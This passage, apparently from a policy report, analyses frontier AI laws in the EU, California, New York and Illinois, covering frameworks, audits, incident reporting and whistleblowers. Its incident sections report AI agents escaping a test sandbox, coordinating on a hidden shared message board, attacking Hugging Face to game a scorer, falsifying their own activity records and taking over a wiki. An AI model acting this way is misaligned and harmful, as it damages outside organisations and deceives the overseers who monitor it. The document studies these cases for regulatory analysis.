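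The developer sets out that defence in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report gives the safety margins and the conditions under which the defence would no longer hold. It also contains all the relevant test results, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and the techniques the developer plans to use on the model over the next six months. For each relevant test, it includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so officials can see what the model did, which readers of a Californian summary usually can't. A developer that used no outside evaluator must explain why it didn't need one.

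Signatories must give the AI Office the framework unredacted, and the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. They publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. At least once a year, they must check whether they have followed their framework and record any departures and the reasons. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests frontier models, has published an example framework that marks which parts come from the Code. The example includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and a log of changes.

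The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Signing does not by itself prove that a company complies with the AI Act.

The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrections, have a model taken off the market, and impose fines. These powers took effect days after the Hugging Face break-in. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

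The AI Office used its powers quickly. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and these were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Developers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

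### One model from training to release

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains its first frontier model, Model A, which is the model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations from the previous section. The company has offices in all three states, sells in Europe and has signed the Code. It settles its plans and starts training on 1 March 2027, uses the model internally from June, and releases it on 1 September.

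| When | Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March 2027 | Disclosure statements | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services; the Illinois emergency management agency |
| 1 March | Safety framework under California and New York law | The public |
| By 15 March | Notice that the model will pass the EU threshold | European Commission |
| By 19 April | Full framework under the Code, which the company must approve within four weeks of the notice | AI Office |
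| Every three months once internal use begins | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Cal OES; the New York office; the Illinois agency |
| By 1 September | Transparency report, with risk summaries in machine-readable form for Illinois | The public |
| By 1 September | Model Report | AI Office |
| By 1 September | Summary of the content used for training | The public, under EU law |
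| 1 January 2028 | Safety framework under Illinois law | The public |
| By 1 March 2028 | Updated Model Report, if Model A is still among the company's most capable and has changed | AI Office |

The framework is due on the first day of training because the American definitions cover anyone who has "initiated" the training of a frontier model, and California and New York allow no grace period. One well-written framework could satisfy all three states, and a fuller version could also satisfy the Code. The company may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith.

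The company does not need anyone's approval to release Model A. The state agencies receive no advance copy of the transparency report, and the AI Office may first see the Model Report on release day.

### Broken promises and vague ones

Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model if novices using it complete more than a tenth of the steps in a weapons test, while another writes that it will apply appropriate safeguards. Both then release models with which novices complete a fifth of the steps. The Attorney General has a clear case against the first developer but a difficult one against the second, so a cautious lawyer would advise both to write the vaguer promise next time.

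A law that enforces whatever a company chose to write has a serious flaw, because the company can write a vague plan. The ten matters that a framework must cover limit this somewhat. A framework that omits how the developer defines and tests its thresholds does not comply, however faithfully the company follows it, and New York raises the minimum further by requiring detail. The ban on misleading statements also applies to a company with a vague plan once it tells the public that its model is safe.

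California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is little to a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer that wants customers and staff to trust it may therefore decide that a precise commitment is worth the legal risk. But a penalty this small also gives a company little reason, on its own, to keep an expensive promise.

The better argument for the duty is that it discourages companies from breaking safety promises under commercial pressure. Before SB 53, a developer that was losing ground to a competitor could skip a promised test and tell no one. Now it risks a lawsuit for skipping the test, and misleading the public about it would be a second violation. It can still drop the test by rewriting the framework and publishing a reason, but outsiders can then see the change and criticise it. The duty should therefore do most to stop companies from quietly abandoning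 good plans, though it does little about plans that were poor from the beginning.

Checking whether companies follow their plans is harder than finding out what they have written. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the commitments and practices that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. Such a comparison can show whether a legal requirement has a precedent in the industry, but not whether employees ran a promised test properly. The paper also came out in July 2025, before either SB 53 or the EU duties applied.

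In California, an outsider can check that a framework exists, that it addresses the ten matters, and that a transparency report appeared on time. Checking anything else requires access to the company's records. The EU's AI Office can now demand those records, but EU law requires it to keep much of what it receives confidential. Starting in 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to see unredacted versions.

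### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A developer could argue that SB 53 forces it to state views on a disputed question, whether its product might help to kill people, and to post them on its website. The federal government may also make this argument. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) notes that President Trump's executive order on AI directs the Justice Department to identify and challenge state AI laws that may violate the First Amendment.

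Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can fairly easily require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. Courts usually apply a much stricter test when a state compels other kinds of speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied stricter tests to two of the state's internet laws. It ruled against one law's requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, and the other's requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children.

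Much of a transparency report is factual, including the release date, supported languages and test results. An assessment of catastrophic risk is closer to the material in the Ninth Circuit cases, because it requires judgement and experts disagree about how likely the harm is.

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a framework describes the company's own procedures and that the state doesn't require it to express any particular opinion. A developer may write that it thinks the risk is negligible, as long as the statement is honest and reasonable. It can redact secrets, and the leading companies published such documents before any law required them to. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because the social media companies were also describing their own policies. A stronger argument is that those policies governed which opinions people could post, while a safety framework covers tests of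 whether a model can help build weapons and the theft of model weights, though a developer would answer that a model's output is also speech.

Courts might also strike down requirements to submit confidential documents. The Ninth Circuit treated the assessments of harm to children as compelled speech even though they went to state officials and not to the public, and the same reasoning could threaten the summaries sent to Cal OES. The ban on false statements would be easier to defend, because it forces no one to speak and states have long punished businesses that mislead the public. But if developers no longer had to publish anything, they could comply with the ban by staying silent.

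## Independent audits of frontier developers

Anyone can read a developer's safety framework, but checking whether its staff followed it requires access to the developer's records. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to do this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification. The auditor checks only whether the developer complied with the act and its own framework, even if that framework is weak.

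### How the Illinois audit works

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. The company with $2 billion in revenue that released Model A must hire auditors from the start of 2028. The start-up whose revenue passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, so its duty begins on 31 March. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The framework requirement starts on the same day as the audit duty, so the first auditors will have little to examine for some months.

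The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in safety researchers could qualify.

The audit covers one section of the act, which requires a framework, transparency reports and regular summaries of risk from internal use, and bans misleading statements. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would check whether the developer followed the incident procedure in its framework, but would not have to check whether it reported an incident to the state on time.

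The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then writes a report that contains:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance;
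- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the methods of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages such conflicts.

The lead auditor signs the report to certify these results, not the safety of a model. The words "substantially" and "material" leave the auditor some discretion, so one late summary might not count against the developer.

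Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it on the same grounds as its other published documents. The act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, but the audit provisions do not require developers to provide unredacted reports.

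A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A critical report doesn't itself trigger a penalty, but the Attorney General could use it to find violations to sue over, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework is breaking the law.

### Three kinds of check

People use the word "audit" for at least three jobs. The developer in the previous section, for example, promised not to release a model if novices could use it to complete more than a tenth of a weapons test. A compliance auditor asks whether the developer ran that test as described, what the result was, and who approved the release. A capability evaluator runs the test, or a better one, and so needs access to the model and perhaps to a version without safeguards. Someone judging whether the risk is acceptable asks whether a tenth is a sensible limit. Test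 results can't settle that question, because the answer depends on how much danger the public should bear in exchange for the model's benefits.

Illinois and the EU Code of Practice give these jobs to different people.

| Job | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Checking compliance with the framework | Outside auditor, every year | The developer, at least once a year |
| Testing what the model can do | The developer; outside testers if its framework provides for them | The developer and outside evaluators, with exceptions |
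| Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer | The developer, which must defend its conclusion to the AI Office |

The Code's outside evaluators test models for systemic risks before release. A signatory may do without them if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. If it found none, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Illinois has no exception for a developer that can't find an auditor.

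The public learns more about a model's dangers from an outside test than from a compliance audit, but an audit is better at catching a company that ran the promised test, got a bad result and released the model anyway. A developer that operates in both jurisdictions will be subject to both checks, but neither gives an outsider the final decision on release.

### A weak framework followed perfectly

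Suppose a developer writes a framework that addresses all ten required matters, but badly. The developer treats a model as dangerous only if it can design a new pathogen with no human help, and tests for this with 50 multiple-choice questions. If a model crosses that threshold, the developer will add a warning to its terms of use. The chief executive reviews the results before each release. Outsiders may test models "where we judge it useful", but none have done so yet.

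The developer then does exactly this. Its auditor reads the test records, confirms that the chief executive reviewed them, and compares the published summaries with the originals. The auditor correctly finds substantial compliance with no material deviations. The developer can publish that finding, and many readers will probably take it to mean that the model is safe.

The auditor could still report some useful findings, such as a framework that left out one of the ten matters or safety staff who had no power to delay a release. If the developer had made a misleading public statement, such as advertising "rigorous testing by independent experts", the auditor could report a violation, because the section under audit bans false statements. An attentive reader might also learn from the description of methods how little there was to check.

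The auditor could not count the weak test or the high threshold as a deviation, because the act sets no minimum standard for either. The act also does not give the auditor a clear right to use the model. It grants access to materials needed for the audit, but a developer could argue that checking compliance requires only documents. The act does not forbid the auditor from adding that the framework is poor, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason not to.

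Supporters of SB 315 knew about this limit. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could do everything in its framework, have the evaluator confirm it, and still have a model that is "a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants outside evaluators to judge when models are ready for release. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the related problem of vague promises, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't check compliance with that phrase because a company can meet it without soliciting any input.

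The audit is therefore most useful when a company has made specific promises, but it also gives companies more reason to make vague ones.

### The audit that New York dropped

Daniel Didech, later the House sponsor of SB 315, proposed a yearly audit in February 2025. His bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have required a report from a "reputable third-party auditor" on whether a developer had followed its own protocol.

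Five weeks later a New York senator introduced a bill with a stronger version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which became the RAISE Act. It required developers to write their protocols in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. The Attorney General could read the auditor's report unredacted. The section that auditors checked for compliance also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. An auditor would therefore have had to consider whether the safeguards were good enough, and the developer with the weak framework could have failed the audit.

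New York legislators removed the audit requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025. The text they passed, which the New York State Senate published as bill 6953-B, keeps the ban on unreasonable risk. The bill texts don't support the NYU Stern Center's account that New York passed the audit requirement and later removed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) also reports that an earlier amendment removed the requirement, and that later negotiations with Governor Hochul removed the ban on unreasonable risk. The New York regulator's power to write rules probably doesn't include ordering audits.

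One provision of SB 315 could spread independent audits beyond Illinois. Developers may comply with a federal law or standard instead of the state act only if the state agency designates it, and the agency may designate only laws or standards that require equivalent independent audits. Those federal audits would have to cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not.

### The shortage of auditors and standards

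The trade groups that opposed SB 315 objected mainly to the audit. In testimony on 26 May 2026, NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, argued that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing frontier model safety, so a developer would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or risk a fine. It asked legislators to delete the audit, or at least to delay it until a study had shown that such audits were possible. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would make highly subjective decisions without national standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center.

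The complaint also came from outside the industry. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents the argument that the act describes a profession that does not exist. An early draft said so little about qualifications that one senator complained his next-door neighbour could serve as the auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators then added rules on who may audit and what the report must contain, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state emergency management agency had all suggested changes.

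Auditing standards cover how an auditor plans the work, how much evidence to collect and when to refuse to sign, while safety standards cover what a developer should do. The Illinois audit can work without agreed safety standards because the auditor measures the developer against the developer's own framework. The act as signed contains no test of "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, so NetChoice's complaint that no auditor could decide what counts as unreasonable does not apply to it.

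The complaint about auditing standards is stronger. SB 315 requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", which is American accountants' term for the rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules help with independence and record-keeping, but they don't specify how many test transcripts an auditor should read or how to check whether engineers tried hard enough to bring out any dangerous abilities the model has. Two competent auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work when examining the same company in 2028.

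The NYU Stern Center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will create demand for the missing expertise. It suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers run a trial audit first. These are sensible answers to the claim that the duty is impossible, since auditors routinely check whether companies followed their own written procedures. But the first reports will probably vary in quality, and readers will have to check the methods before trusting the conclusions.

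Unlike the trade groups, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers most closely involved, supported the bill. Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Nine days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer set out the company's view in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He lists "independent, objective audits" among the three core elements that states should share, and praises Illinois for requiring verification of key disclosures. He also warns states against "highly technical reviews", which he thinks federal experts should carry out because they have the resources and access to classified systems.

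OpenAI thus endorses outside compliance checks at the state level, but wants the federal government to test the models. Illinois's act fits that division well. OpenAI's support is still meaningful, because an auditor may find embarrassing failures. But that support requires little of a company that already publishes a framework, and OpenAI says it wants matching state laws to become a national standard.

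### Who chooses and pays

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. One similarity, which supporters of the comparison may not intend, is that financial audits and the Illinois audit are both limited in what they show. A clean financial audit means that a company's accounts are fairly presented. Investors know it doesn't mean the shares are a good purchase, but the public has had no practice interpreting the Illinois audit.

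In other respects financial auditors have far more support. Companies can't write their own accounting rules, and auditors need a licence. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it emerged that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. It also required a new lead audit partner every five years, put a committee of the company's board in charge of hiring the auditor, and created a public body to inspect audit firms.

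SB 315 has none of these four protections. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor may also sell the developer advice on writing its framework. If an auditor's employee still owns shares from an old job at the developer, the auditor might only have to list the conflict in the report. Such cases are likely, because many of the people who understand frontier model safety have worked for the few companies that need auditing. With so few potential clients, an auditor that loses one may also struggle to replace it.

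A state official could choose the auditor instead, with developers paying into a common fund. This would remove the auditor's reason to please the developer. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the act, so the method of payment would not be new. But the state would need an agency that could tell good auditors from bad ones, and a developer's secrets might go to a firm it had good reason to distrust.

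Developers' concern about secrets is reasonable, because an auditor who learns how a company protects its model weights becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal them. But a ban on taking notes can prevent the auditor from keeping the evidence that another expert would need to check the work. SB 315 provides no way to settle disputes over such restrictions, so the auditor's main recourse is to describe the restrictions in the report or refuse to sign it.

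### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government approves to evaluate models or developers under a statute. Illinois's auditors don't qualify because the state doesn't approve them. In the usual proposal, the government sets a required result, such as a limit on how much a model may help a novice trying to make a weapon, and licenses organisations that show they can test for it. A developer hires one of these organisations to examine its models and the company and decide whether to certify them. The government can revoke the licence of an organisation that does this carelessly. Some versions also give certified developers protection in lawsuits. Bills in Congress and California would rely on outside evaluators in different ways.

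One argument for these organisations is that governments struggle to hire staff. Private bodies can pay more than a regulator such as the EU's small evaluation unit, and can change their tests without waiting for a legislature. Licensing would also address the complaint about unqualified auditors. Because the government would set the required result, a developer could no longer pass by following a weak plan of its own.

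Critics worry that developers would pick the most lenient evaluator. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Before 2008, banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The threat of losing a licence should discourage lenient evaluations, but only if officials can recognise a bad one, which takes some of the expertise they lacked in the first place. Private evaluators may also lack the classified information needed for tests involving nuclear or biological weapons, which is a reason to leave at least those tests to a government body such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

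Protection from lawsuits is the most doubtful part of the proposal. It gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but it weakens an injured person's claim against the developer if the evaluator makes a mistake. A licensing scheme could do without the protection by making certification compulsory. To deal with lenient evaluators, the government could assign an evaluator to each developer instead of letting the developer choose.

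## Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

Audits happen only once a year. Between them, officials depend on the developer to report incidents, or on its employees if the developer doesn't. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report.

### What a developer must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

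- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes or copying, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

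The first three items require harm. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under the first item until someone got hurt. The fourth requires no harm, but it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exception, a developer that tested its models for deception would have to report the deception its tests elicited.

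New York and Illinois use the same four items almost word for word. In all three states, every frontier developer must report incidents, including the start-up with $40 million in sales, but only large developers face penalties for failing to report.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act's definition covers a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) also names serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. A single death is enough and harm to mental health counts, so a suicide linked to a chatbot could be reportable in the EU. The American frontier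 laws would probably not cover it.

### Deadlines and confidentiality

| Rules | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Cal OES |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
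| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

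In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury from an incident must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police rather than the office that receives ordinary reports.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the reporting deadline when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it has reason to believe one has. A developer might argue that the "or" lets it wait for its own formal determination, even if its engineers had good reason a week earlier to believe that an incident had occurred. Illinois avoids this problem by using only the reasonable-belief test.

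The American reports can be short. They must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that has signed the EU Code must also describe the harm, the chain of events and its response. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report includes a root cause analysis that covers the inputs that led to the harmful outputs and any safeguards that failed. The European Commission has published a template for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

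All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, though officials may pass them to other parts of government. The public will get yearly summaries of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may find it hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing which developer was involved.

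### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

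The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which began on 11 July.

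Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents also falsified records of their own activity. METR found such changes, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

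OpenAI decided what METR could examine. The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how well OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, although METR reported that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, has the legal power to investigate plane crashes without an airline's invitation.

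### Whether the laws required a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. He seems to be right about the first three kinds of incident. The agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which are two of the pathways in the definition of catastrophic risk. But nobody reported a death, an injury, or damage close to $1 billion.

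The fourth kind is harder to rule out. The law excludes some evaluations, but only from this fourth kind, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to bring out deception against itself. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The falsified records could count as deception meant to subvert monitoring, though OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the people responsible for security.

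Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack on a real company by 700 agents acting against their instructions is some evidence that a far more damaging attack could happen the same way. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small and that breaking into one company falls far short of causing $1 billion in damage. A court could decide either way, so the case for a report was stronger than the state's answer suggests.

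If SB 53 did require a report, it is unclear when the 15 days began. OpenAI might say that they began when it connected the attack to its test, or later, when it found the falsified records. Mission Local notes that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, which a prosecutor might cite to argue for an earlier date. But the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the critical safety incident itself, and earlier warning signs may not be enough.

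The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. Because their definitions are the same, it would have been just as unclear under them whether the break-in counted as a reportable incident. The 72-hour deadline would have applied only if it did.

The EU Code covers the break-in much more clearly. It lists a cyberattack as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI, which has signed the Code, would have had five days to report the incident after learning that its models were involved. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a possible defence. The Act's reporting duty begins once a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The defence would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe. It also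 fits poorly with the Code, whose signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

KQED cites an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies. Anthropic had a similar incident, and a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). Such informal warnings may contain much less information than the Code requires.

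OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission about a different case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly unnoticed. TNW reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". The case also exposed a gap in the Code. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the four deadlines applied, if any.

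Mission Local reports that California's Attorney General announced an investigation into the break-in. The state sued OpenAI over it in November, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

### Near misses, over-reporting and leaks

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories reporting a serious incident include any patterns of near misses that seem connected to it, but they have no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself. The American laws do not mention near misses, and only the deception item could cover one.

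OpenAI asked California on 21 August to change this. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a proposal to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The definition of an incident already covers unreleased models, although a model partway through training may not yet have reached 10^26 operations. The word "could" is the more important change, because a developer would no longer need to wait for an injury.

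Sceptics noted that OpenAI was advertising how capable its unreleased models were while taking credit for restraint. The proposal is also narrow. It would cover another incident like the Hugging Face one, but perhaps not one like the German wiki incident, where the agents may not have touched any confidential information.

None of the three state laws treats the discovery of a dangerous ability in a test as an incident that must be reported. In August, for example, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, according to Fortune (2026). Officials might learn of such a discovery only from the developer's next confidential summary of risks from internal use, which could be months away.

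SB 53 has so far required too few reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed cases in 2026 in which their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that the law covered none of them. The usual objection to a lower threshold is that officials would be overwhelmed by trivial reports. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all of AI companies' cybersecurity problems, which is reasonable, since an employee's stolen laptop has little to do with catastrophic risk. But an office that receives reports from only a handful of developers could read several times as many reports as it does now.

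Security is a more serious concern, because a description of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape or attack the developer. American reports pose little risk because they require so little technical detail. The risk is larger in Europe, where a full report includes inputs and failed safeguards, but officials would also need those details to warn other developers. If California lowered its reporting threshold, it could keep the first report short and let officials request the rest through a secure channel.

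KQED compares the frontier laws with California's data-breach law, which requires a hacked company to disclose that it has lost people's information. Those people can then change their passwords or watch their bank accounts, whereas a confidential report to Cal OES does not directly help the next company that an agent might attack. The comparison with data protection in act legal is more encouraging, because European companies already have to notify regulators of data breaches and are not automatically penalized when they do. Developers may report more readily if officials treat AI incidents the same way.

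None of these rules helps if the developer doesn't notice the incident. Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI understood its own part in it, and outside researchers found the takeover of the German wiki. The three states let members of the public report incidents, so a victim could go to the authorities directly. But officials must review reports from developers, and only "may" review reports from anyone else.

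### Who counts as a whistleblower

Employees may know about a problem long before officials or victims do. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would normally qualify, but an accountant who comes across the test results would not. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis, but legislators removed that protection.

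A covered employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

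The second ground is broad because a large frontier developer violates SB 53 if it departs from its own safety framework. For example, a developer might promise in its framework that agents in cybersecurity tests will have no internet access. An engineer responsible for those tests who finds that they do have access can report this to the Attorney General without having to show that 50 people might die. A vague framework weakens the audit, and it also weakens employees' protection, because the engineer then has to rely on the first ground, which is much harder to meet.

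Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. Anonymity may offer little protection on a team of six, where colleagues can guess who knew about a particular test.

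An employee who suffers retaliation in California can sue. If the employee shows that the protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order the developer to pay the employee's legal fees. It can also block the developer's action while the case continues, and must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak if it didn't.

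Illinois copied the definition of a covered employee, the grounds for a report and the internal channel, but left out the rules on burden of proof, legal fees and court orders. The text from the Illinois General Assembly also creates no private right of action and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a penalty, so an employee would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. The act exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public disclosure, but the section number is a drafting mistake because the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court may have to decide whether those reports are confidential.

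New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects workers who report violations of law or substantial dangers to public safety to a supervisor or a public body. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The Code adds little, since it lists a ban on retaliation only as one example of a "healthy risk culture".

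### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

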